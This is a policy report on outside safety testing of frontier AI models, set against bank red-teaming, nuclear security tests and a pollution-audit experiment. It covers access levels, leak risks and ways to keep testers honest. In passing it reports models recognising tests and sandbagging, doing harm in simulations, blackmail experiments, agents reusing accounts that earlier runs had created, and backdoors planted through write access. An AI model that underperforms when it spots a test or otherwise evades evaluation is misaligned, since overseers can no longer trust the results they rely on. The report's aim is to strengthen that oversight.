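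The testers attack systems that customers are using, which could interrupt payments or damage data. The head of the control team can suspend the test if the danger becomes too great. If the defenders discover the testers, the control team tries to find a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, testers and defenders can work together for the rest of the attack phase.

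The defenders learn about the test only after the attack is over. The testers write a report within four weeks, and the defenders use it to write their own on which actions they noticed and what their logs recorded. The two sides then replay the attack. They also try ideas the testers had no chance to use, an exercise called purple teaming because it mixes the red and blue teams.

Banks do not pass or fail the test, so they have less reason to cheat than a guard company whose pay depends on its performance. Some temptation remains because the bank's supervisors assess the results and the repair plan afterwards. The EU rules strongly encourage authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during its test, which should make the bank's staff more open with them.

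### Who may carry out the attack

The intelligence firm must always come from outside the bank. If the ECB classes the bank as significant, the testers must also come from outside, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). Other institutions may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but at least every third test must use outside testers, according to the legal text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. A mixed team counts as internal, so a bank cannot meet the requirement by adding one consultant to its own team.

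Internal testers already know what the bank's alarms can detect, which makes them less like a real outside attacker. The ECB recommends that institutions using internal testers add at least an experienced outside manager, who may also notice things that the bank's staff have stopped seeing.

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The firm must supply five references from earlier work and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. One company may provide both the intelligence and the testers, but must keep the two groups of staff separate.

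The bank still chooses and pays the firm, which will probably want to be hired again. The authority can block an unsuitable choice, and it follows the test closely enough to notice some kinds of leniency. But a test manager who reads weekly reports might not realise that a better team would have got further.

### One country's test accepted in another

Large banks operate in many countries, and each country's authority could reasonably want its own test. The attestation records when a test took place, how many days the attack lasted, which functions it covered, whether the bank used internal testers, and which documents the authority examined. An authority elsewhere in the EU can then recognise the test instead of ordering another.

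Foreign authorities can also take part from the start. The lead authority notifies authorities in other countries where the bank runs critical functions, and they have 20 working days to ask to observe the test or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope, the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. The lead authority can limit the number of participants, because too many could slow the test and would make it harder to keep secret.

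According to the preamble to DORA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an attestation exists only so that authorities can recognise one another's tests, and it does not prevent them from following up on the results. It does not certify that the bank is secure. The authority can ask the bank to leave sensitive details out of the reports it submits, so regulators can check the test without collecting instructions for attacking Europe's banks.

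The authority can withhold the attestation if the bank breaks the rules, and a breach of secrecy alone can be enough. The ECB can also end a test and make a significant bank repeat it. This gives the control team a strong reason not to warn its colleagues, since a warning could lead to another year of work for the bank.

AI institutes would find this kind of recognition useful because it could spare a developer from preparing the same model for several governments. European authorities can accept one another's tests because they have agreed on how to run them, but the members of the international AI network have only begun to agree on methods. In 2025, their graders gave different verdicts on the same records.

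### Who knows what, and what it costs to keep it that way

| | Y-12, June 2003 | US power plants under NRC-led tests | European banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the defenders know a test is coming? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who should know the attack plan beforehand? | The planners, who included staff of the guard company | The NRC, the attackers and a few plant staff sworn to secrecy | The control team, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority |
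| When do the defenders learn the plan? | Two saw all four attacks the day before | During the attack | After the attack has ended |

Nuclear sites have good reason to announce their tests, because their guards carry real weapons and a surprise attack could get someone killed. But an announced test cannot show whether a bored guard would notice intruders on an ordinary night. A bank can use an unannounced test to find out whether its staff would spot an attack during a normal week, because a surprised analyst is unlikely to do anything worse than shut down a system or call the police.

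Most of the effort in the nuclear regimes goes into the day of the mock attack. Y-12 officials put the cost of a live test at $50,000 to $85,000, so the site relied on computer simulations and checked only some of them with live tests. At a power plant, the NRC's method requires a second set of guards, controllers at every post, and contractors to follow the attackers. The NRC would have had to hire 40 full-time staff to create its own attack force, and it chose to rely on the industry instead.

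Mock attacks on banks mainly take up skilled people's time. If the smallest permitted team of testers worked full time for 12 weeks, and the smallest intelligence team for four, they would do 44 person-weeks of work. The control team's work is additional, and that team must keep the test secret for most of a year.

AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days before its release, whereas the minimum for a bank test is 12 weeks. The two periods are not directly comparable, because software agents can do in hours what takes human testers weeks. But a 12-week minimum would be much harder for an AI developer to accept, because it may have to delay a launch, while a bank carries on with its business during a test.

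## How much access testers need and what it can leak

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a visiting team's access into what testers can do to the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one doesn't fully make up for too little of another. For example, a team that receives the training records on Monday and has to report on Friday will have little time to study them.

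### The access levels

The paper combines these choices into the levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Tests this allows | Errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests, read answers and written reasoning, switch filters off, use versions without trained refusals | The model's standing instructions, its safeguards, the topics left out of its training | Searching for dangerous skills and obvious jailbreaks | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
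| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on their own data, see the scores for possible next words and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests | Training refusals away, aiming attacks at weak spots in the filters | Missing skills that requests alone don't bring out; errors from too few samples |
| AL3, white-box | See and change the model's internal states, test the filters separately | Full internal test reports, details of the training data | Looking inside the model for hidden skills or deliberate failure | Missing behaviour that never shows in the answers |

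Full AL1 access requires that testers can use the model without its trained refusals. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both left the refusals in place, so neither company's testers had full AL1 access.

The main gain at AL2 is that testers can train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. A model might fail a test because it lacks the skill or because it has been trained not to use it. If testers train it on examples of the task and it still fails, lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation. Deeper access can also make testers less likely to exaggerate a danger, by showing them how the developer ran its own tests.

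The case for AL3 relies on tests of openly available models, where attacks on the internals have uncovered behaviour that ordinary requests missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside team that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue for looking inside models, but Tlaie is also an author of the Charnock paper, so the two papers are not independent support.

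The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when a launch depends on the result. A model that its developer rates "Critical" for hacking seems to belong at AL3, or at least AL2.

Developers fall furthest short of these standards in the time they give testers. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth of the minimum. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

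Preparation can partly make up for a short testing window. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, so it could learn a lot in four days. But preparation helps only with dangers the testers expected, because if they discover a new one on the third day, they have no time to build a test for it. A long window has a drawback too, because the developer may change the model so much during testing that it never releases the version the testers had.

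### What European rules require

Charnock and colleagues wanted to make a vague European standard more concrete. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains voluntary commitments that help developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise to give outside testers adequate access, including, where "appropriate", access to a model's internal states and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

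The glossary defines "appropriate" only in general terms, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer could therefore call the access it gives appropriate whether it offers only an API or opens up its model's internals. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their own interpretation.

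The Code is clearer about time, giving 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. It also lets developers skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if they searched early for qualified testers, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand access to a model and evaluate it, either to check compliance or to investigate serious risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

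The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the most experienced testing firms, which gained their experience working for developers.

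The Commission does not appear to have compelled a test yet. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026. If the Commission does demand a test, American limits on foreign testers could leave a developer with contradictory orders.

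### How many failed runs are enough

Suppose a visiting team gives a model a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. The model may still be able to do the task occasionally. If its chance of success on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible success rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

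(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a model with a 2% rate gets this result | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 13% | $16,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | Almost zero | $168,000 |

(The $168 is GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.)

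A hundred failed attempts are just enough to rule out a success rate of 3%, but not 2%. A thousand are just enough to rule out 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.2% could be dangerous if failure has few consequences for the attacker, because someone who tried 1,000 times would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule works only if the runs are independent. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had created, so their runs were linked. A fault in the test can do more harm, because if a misnamed file makes the task impossible, 1,000 failures are no more informative than one.

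The result also covers only the instructions and tools that the testers used. An attacker may find better ones. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading their runs over many approaches, but then they have fewer runs of each. Four hundred runs split equally among 20 approaches leave an upper bound of about 14% for each approach.

Grey-box access can reduce the number of runs testers need. With black-box access, they would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. With grey-box access to the model's scores for each possible next word, they can calculate the probability of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. This takes far less computation, but it works best for short answers that testers can write down in advance. It helps little with a 15-hour attack on a network, which can succeed in too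 many ways to list.

Long tasks therefore still need many runs, and a short test window makes them harder to complete. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per run, a team with four days would have to keep about 160 runs going at once to complete 1,000. Many developers limit how many requests a customer can send, so they would have to lift those limits for the testers.

### When the model recognises the test

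A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This matters most when testers want to know what a model tends to do, because they need it to behave as it would in real use. It can also affect tests of skill if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 very rarely deceived people in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that this might have been because the model noticed the tests rather than because it was honest. The Code treats recognising a test and then underperforming as a form of deception, and asks developers to use testing methods that minimise this risk.

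Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. In Anthropic's earlier blackmail experiments, Claude behaved better when it stated that it was in a test. But in the recreated Mythos 5 incident, newer models sometimes did severe harm after correctly recognising a simulation, perhaps because they believed nobody could get hurt.

AISI's simulations with Mythos 5 showed that a model's stated belief can also be misleading. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous because it thinks it is in a test.

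Recognition also weakens the statistics. Suppose a model would sometimes sabotage its users' work but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 runs, only 100 are informative, and the upper bound goes back up from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises 99%, only ten are informative and the bound is 26%. The testers don't know which runs are informative. They can discard runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so.

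Deeper access could help with this. At AL3, testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's internal states, or change those states and see whether its behaviour changes. Full records of the developer's own tests would help them judge whether a model is well behaved or has only learned to recognise tests. Testers with only black-box access have to make the test more convincing, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed how much harm outsiders can suffer when the test environment is real.

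### What the Access–Risk Matrix covers

More access also gives a visiting team more to leak. Hurel and colleagues compare the dangers in their Access–Risk Matrix, a table with a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. The seven risk categories are:

- model theft, which means getting a working copy of the model
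- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden backdoor or removing safeguards
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- credential compromise, meaning stolen passwords and other logins
- access persistence, when access stays open after the test has ended.

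An eighth column covers weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, which can result from any of the others.

A "high" rating means that the access is a main way of causing the harm, and that an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without that access. The rating does not measure how likely the harm is. For example, ordinary requests rate "high" for jailbreaks, although the public can also send requests once a model is on sale.

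Write access to a model's internals, meaning the ability to change them, has the worst overall rating, with "high" scores for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and lingering access. Someone who can only read the weights might steal them, but someone who can change them could plant a backdoor. A backdoor affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak normally ends with the conversation.

This seems to conflict with the advice of Charnock and colleagues, who include fine-tuning, a form of write access, in AL2 and consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on which copy of the model the testers change. If they fine-tune a separate copy, and the developer keeps that copy on its own computers and deletes it afterwards, their changes can't reach customers. The remaining danger is that someone steals or misuses the altered copy. Some developers already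 sell fine-tuning to customers, so fine-tuning access is probably safer than the matrix implies. The "high" ratings are easier to justify for testers who can edit the model that the company will release.

Stolen logins and forgotten accounts are a risk at every level of access because they give an outsider whatever the tester had. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from an AI chatbot called Drift and used them to take large amounts of customer data from Salesforce, a business software platform. The tokens made the thieves look like a trusted service, so they didn't need to defeat Salesforce's defences. A test account with black-box access is less valuable, but if its filters are off, a criminal could use it to plan attacks.

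Hurel and colleagues say both problems make every kind of access more dangerous, yet four of the 16 relevant cells in the matrix are marked "not applicable". One of the four covers lingering access to read a model's internals, though a forgotten account that can read the weights is surely more dangerous than one that can only query the model.

Few of the paper's examples come from outside testing. One of the closest is from February 2023, when Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer can avoid this particular accident by keeping the weights on its own computers, which even AL3 normally allows.

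The study argues for managed access instead of blanket restrictions and makes developers at least partly responsible for every control. These conclusions don't suggest that it exaggerates the risks of letting outsiders in, as readers might suspect because of Google's funding.

A bigger limitation here is that the study covers only testing firms and independent researchers, not AISI and CAISI. Their staff may be easier to vet, but a developer has reason to worry about even a careful government tester, because the tester's government might want a dangerous capability for its own spies. A developer would also find it much harder to enforce a contract against a foreign government.

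### Distillation and the transcripts testers keep

Distillation lets a thief copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights, by training another model on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Because of distillation, Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary requests "medium" for model theft.

Grey-box access makes a model easier to copy. An imitator can learn more from each answer by seeing the scores for possible next words than by seeing only the word the model chooses. Testers can also use the scores to work out details of the model's size and design. Developers therefore have strong reason to guard these scores, even though they make tests more precise.

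Testers may also keep the answers for a long time. Each run produces a transcript, and many of those METR examined at OpenAI were millions of tokens long. At a cautious one million tokens per run, and roughly four characters per token:

| Plan | Transcripts for one task | Text | Transcripts for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 100 | 100 million tokens, about 0.4 gigabytes | 2,000 |
| 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 1 billion tokens, about 4 gigabytes | 20,000 |

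For a single task, the larger plan would produce almost as many transcripts as the 1,300 that METR needed software to read. The plan's transcripts for that task would still fit on a cheap memory stick.

A thousand transcripts of one kind of task are probably too narrow to reproduce a model's general abilities, but they could help a rival improve at that task, especially if they include the model's full reasoning, which customers often can't see. Transcripts from a hacking or biology test may also contain working attacks or dangerous instructions, because the testers used a version without safeguards. A thief could use these without access to the model.

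### Which controls fit which risks

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls. Most make some part of the test harder.

| Risk | Control | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Secure enclaves, or workspaces that testers can't export files from | Testers can't freely use their own tools |
| Distillation | Limits on requests, a ban on collecting answers for training | Fewer runs, so weaker statistics |
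| Reconstruction | Only the documents needed for the task | Testers may not know what to ask for |
| Accidental exposure | Security training, deletion of data after the test | Nobody can recheck deleted results |
| Stolen logins | Hardware keys, the narrowest permissions that work | A little inconvenience |
| Forgotten access | Accounts that expire automatically | Testers must ask again before they can retest |
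| Weaponisation | Vetting, with deeper access for cleared staff | Delay, and fewer eligible testers |

The study's list has no separate entry for model manipulation, the main danger of write access. The closest suggestion, listed under jailbreaks, is to keep fine-tuning inside an isolated environment.

Expiring accounts and hardware keys are the easiest to recommend, because they address problems with almost every kind of access and hardly limit the test. Vetting is reasonable for anyone who might reach unreleased weights, and the Code already requires background checks for contractors in that position. But a vetted tester can still lose a laptop, so vetting works best alongside controls on where the data can go.

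Deleting transcripts is the most awkward safeguard, because it destroys evidence along with the danger of keeping them. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident only in August, when it searched old transcripts. Had a rule required deletion after three months, the incident might never have been found. It might be better to encrypt the transcripts when the test ends and give the tester and the developer half of the key each. Either could then refuse an improper request to open them, although the developer could also refuse a request because the contents would embarrass it.

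### How far secure enclaves have come

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the encrypted model and the testers load their encrypted questions. The hardware produces a signed proof of which program it is running, so both sides can check the program before they release their keys. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the enclave releases only the results the two sides agreed on. In principle, the testers never get the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

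Enclaves are not ready for most frontier tests. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such privacy tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run before anyone could rely on them at scale. For example, the enclave system they cite needs all parties to be online at once. They still list enclaves among the existing safeguards that make AL2 feasible. Both claims can be right if developers use enclaves for small, fixed tests and other controls for the rest.

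Even a fast enclave would suit a hacking test less well than a fixed set of questions with a single score, because a hacking test needs a network, tools and people who can watch for trouble. The joint exercises of the AI institutes also showed that testers often have to read transcripts to find their own mistakes. If the enclave releases only a score, a misnamed file could spoil the result without anyone noticing, but releasing full transcripts would again leave testers holding material that can leak.

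### What the developer can learn about the tests

Testers have secrets too, and ordinary API access exposes them because every question goes to the developer's computers. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

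OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors, and it planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to check, so they had to trust the company whose model had just earned the record score. A developer can also gain an advantage without training on the answers, for instance by using them to pick the version of its model that scores highest.

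A reserved set of problems is a useful check, but 50 problems are too few to detect small differences reliably. If a model solves a quarter of 250 problems that its developer has seen, its score on 50 unseen ones would have to be about 13 percentage points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a smaller gap would probably go undetected.

Leaked questions matter more in a government test because questions about weapons can reveal which steps an intelligence agency considers difficult, and a government can't easily replace them. The testers may also have to share some of them deliberately. Outside organisations have sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could reproduce them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know what triggered it but not which questions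 found nothing, so testers would be wise to withhold those.

Under the Code, developers promise not to store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the testers' permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). For its own evaluations, the Commission can order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

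These protections conflict with the controls against theft. Hurel and colleagues want sessions logged and request patterns reviewed, partly to catch anyone who is copying the model. A developer that can't see the requests also can't stop an agent that starts attacking outsiders, so the testers' own monitoring has to catch it.

As a compromise, the developer could record only when and how much each account uses the model, while the testers keep the prompts and responses and release them if something goes wrong. The developer could still detect crude distillation from the usage figures, because a team that planned 1,000 runs would have no innocent reason to make 100,000, but it could not detect a tester who secretly kept a copy of the 1,000 transcripts.

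## How a friendly tester can be kept honest

Access controls can stop testers from taking a developer's secrets, but not from leaving an awkward result out of a report. A tester can usually soften a report without lying, by giving up on an attack that was close to working, calling a serious flaw "limited", or mentioning it only in an appendix. Honest testers sometimes do these things too, so outsiders have trouble telling a lenient report from a cautious one.

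### Why a tester might go easy

A tester's most obvious motive for leniency is the hope of another invitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testers may avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to future models. This can happen without any threat from the host. METR acknowledged a similar concern when it wrote about OpenAI's incident, though it took no payment.

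Payment adds to the pressure, because a firm that gets most of its income from one developer has a strong reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

The host may also have the right to see a draft, which is reasonable because it can correct mistakes and point out secrets. But a tester who expects the host to dispute every harsh sentence may write fewer of them.

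Government testers have diplomatic reasons to hold back criticism. A British report that embarrassed a large American company could come up in talks about trade or intelligence, and the officials running those talks might prefer milder wording.

Developers that test each other may be tempted in a different way, to go easy on each other and expect the same in return. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough criticism of each other's models in 2025 to make such a bargain unlikely. Still, when a developer praises its rival's model, as Anthropic did then, the praise could be honest or part of an exchange of favours.

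### Testers who exaggerate

Some testers have an incentive to hurt the host rather than please it. A rival could win customers by making a model look dangerous, and a foreign government could use an alarming report to justify restrictions on an imported model. CAISI's commercial mandate, for example, gives it a conflict of interest when it tests Chinese models, though that doesn't show it has exaggerated anything.

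Exaggeration is usually easier to catch than omission. If a tester says a model can break into a network, the developer can ask for the transcript and repeat the attack, unless a government says its evidence is too secret to share. To catch an omission, someone has to search for a result that isn't in the report. A government might also keep quiet about a real flaw so that its own spies can use it, which would leave the same gap in the report as leniency.

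### When softening pays

A simple model shows how strong the checks on a tester have to be. Softening a harsh report pays when

*d* × *b* > *s* × *L*

Here *b* is the value of future access to the host's models, *d* is how much a harsh report would lower the tester's chance of getting it, *s* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *L* is the tester's loss if that happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that future access is worth 2 units to a tester and that a harsh report would lower the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units to the tester. If being caught would lose the tester 5 units, softening leaves the tester worse off on average only when the chance of being caught exceeds 0.8 ÷ 5, or 16%.

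Rechecks by another team could create that risk. If a recheck catches 80% of omissions and nothing else would reveal them, more than 20% of tests (0.16 ÷ 0.8) need a recheck, and the tester must not know in advance which ones.

| Illustrative case | Chance of exposure needed | Share of tests to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 16% | 20% |
| The tester depends on the host twice as much (*b* = 4) | 32% | 40% |
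| A contract mostly guarantees future access (*d* = 0.1) | 4% | 5% |
| Exposure costs twice as much (*L* = 10) | 8% | 10% |
| Rechecks catch only 40% of omissions | 16% | 40% |

The quality of the rechecks matters as much as their number. With the starting numbers, even rechecking every test would not be enough if a recheck caught fewer than 16% of omissions.

The model leaves out that many testers want to do the job properly. It also assumes that exposure hurts the tester, which may be optimistic, because a tester can often defend a mild report as a judgement call.

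### Why a random draw makes favours less valuable

Two companies that always test each other can easily trade favours. Suppose a company would gain 2 from leniency in its own next test and would again lose 5 if exposed. If its partner is sure to return the favour, the chance of exposure has to exceed 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, to deter the trade.

Now suppose six companies form a pool, and a referee picks each company's tester at random from the other five. The company that received the favour has only a one in five chance of being the next tester. The favour is now worth 0.4 on average, and an 8% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

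Drawing testers at random also gives them less reason to go easy on a host in the hope of being invited back, because the host can't replace a harsh tester with a gentle one.

Assigning testers by random draw requires a fairly large pool. With three companies, the chance of getting the same partner next time is still one in two. A draw also doesn't help if all the companies are lenient with each other, since each can expect gentle treatment from whichever tester it gets. Only rechecks from outside the pool would reveal this leniency.

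### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which covered 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest stayed under the old one.

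| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

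The old audits were close to useless. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but when independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

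The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution at those plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator saved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

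The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly everything together. They think the parts depended on one another. Rechecks would have done little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won business. The bonus probably helped, since auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

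Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. These strict-looking rules failed while plants chose and paid their auditors and almost nobody checked the readings. That is a warning for AI, where many proposals rely on accreditation and waiting periods between jobs.

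### What carries over to AI testers

The most useful lesson from Gujarat is that the same people can behave differently under different rules. A developer or government that trusts its testers can still have someone other than the host choose and pay them, which needn't imply that anyone is corrupt.

The random draw is harder to copy because there are few AI testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, and they put Apollo Research's staff at 15 to 20. A test for biological weapons needs different people from a hacking test, so a draw might include only two or three qualified teams, and the home government could remove some of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A red team could stay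 with one developer for two or three years, and the developer would have no say in who comes next.

Pollution is also easier to measure. Gujarat's auditors and recheckers used the same methods at the same places, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. When the AI institutes marked identical records in 2025, their verdicts differed widely with no sign that anyone was being lenient. Paying AI testers a bonus for agreeing with the recheckers could do harm, because a team that found something new would look inaccurate. Rewarding findings that another team can reproduce would be better.

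The largest difference is legal. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while most AI developers can decline a test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". The European Commission's power is closest to the regulator's, because it can compel a test. Even then, honest reports will change a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects the Commission to act on them.

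### Planted flaws

A referee could check a tester by planting a flaw and seeing whether the tester reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and rewards the worker for reporting the change. They didn't need it in Gujarat, because pollution already varied unpredictably.

In AI, the referee could train a copy of the model to misbehave in a particular situation. The main problem is that a team might miss the flaw because it is lenient or because it lacks skill. Suppose an honest, competent team finds 70% of such flaws. It would miss any one flaw 30% of the time, but if there were four independent flaws, it would miss all four less than 1% of the time. The referee would therefore need to plant several flaws before accusing anyone.

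The host's engineers would probably have to help make the altered copy, and they could warn the tester. It would be easier to slip a fake transcript of serious misbehaviour in among the real ones. The tester wouldn't need skill at attacking models to find it, so leaving it out of the draft report would be harder to excuse. After seeing the draft, the referee would have to reveal the fake to keep it out of the published report.

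Planting can also catch exaggeration. If the referee repairs a known flaw without telling the tester, and the tester still reports it, that suggests the tester copied an old finding or made one up.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "canary data", distinctive text that testers put in their questions so that they can later detect whether the developer trained a model on those questions. This could have helped in the FrontierMath dispute. It can expose a dishonest host, but it doesn't help detect a lenient tester.

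### Second teams

Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access. AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so repeating one test in five would have meant six extra tests. If a recheck costs as much as the original test, this would add 20% to the total cost.

A recheck can also wait until after the launch, because it tests the tester. It would then put no pressure on the release date, but the developer would have to preserve the exact model and safeguards that the first team tested. Charnock and colleagues also recommend lasting access to older versions so that other teams can repeat a test.

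Reading the first team's records takes less work than repeating its tests and should reveal results that the team left out of its report. It won't reveal an attack that the team avoided trying because it expected the attack to work. Having other people repeat all the testing with their own ideas is a better check on that.

The second team must not depend on the same host's goodwill, or it may be lenient for the same reasons. This is hard to arrange while the few leading developers decide who sees their models.

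### Money from someone other than the host

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A 10% limit requires at least ten clients, and a 15% limit at least seven. There are too few frontier developers for a specialist firm to meet either limit easily, so Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also take on other work, but consulting for the companies it tests would create a new conflict.

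Several other groups could pay the testers, including insurers, large customers and regulators. Insurers are promising because they lose money if a report understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular source of funding, since there is little evidence on which works best. But at their two highest levels of assurance, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the first members together. This would prevent a company from cutting a particular tester's pay. The companies as a group would still control the money, unless they committed it years ahead or a regulator collected it as a levy.

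Large developers can afford these sums. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A safety research fund backed by industry and philanthropy has over $10 million, according to an announcement copied on Longterm Wiki. That would pay for 16 to 33 basic audits.

Philanthropy can also create conflicts of interest. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, leads an auditing institute called AVERI, which had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Some of that money came from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of his co-authors also work for organisations that would gain from wider auditing. Their proposals may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look at evidence from other industries as well.

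Changing who pays would make little difference for government testers. The British government already funds AISI, so AISI depends on developers mainly for access.

### Publication rights and disclosure

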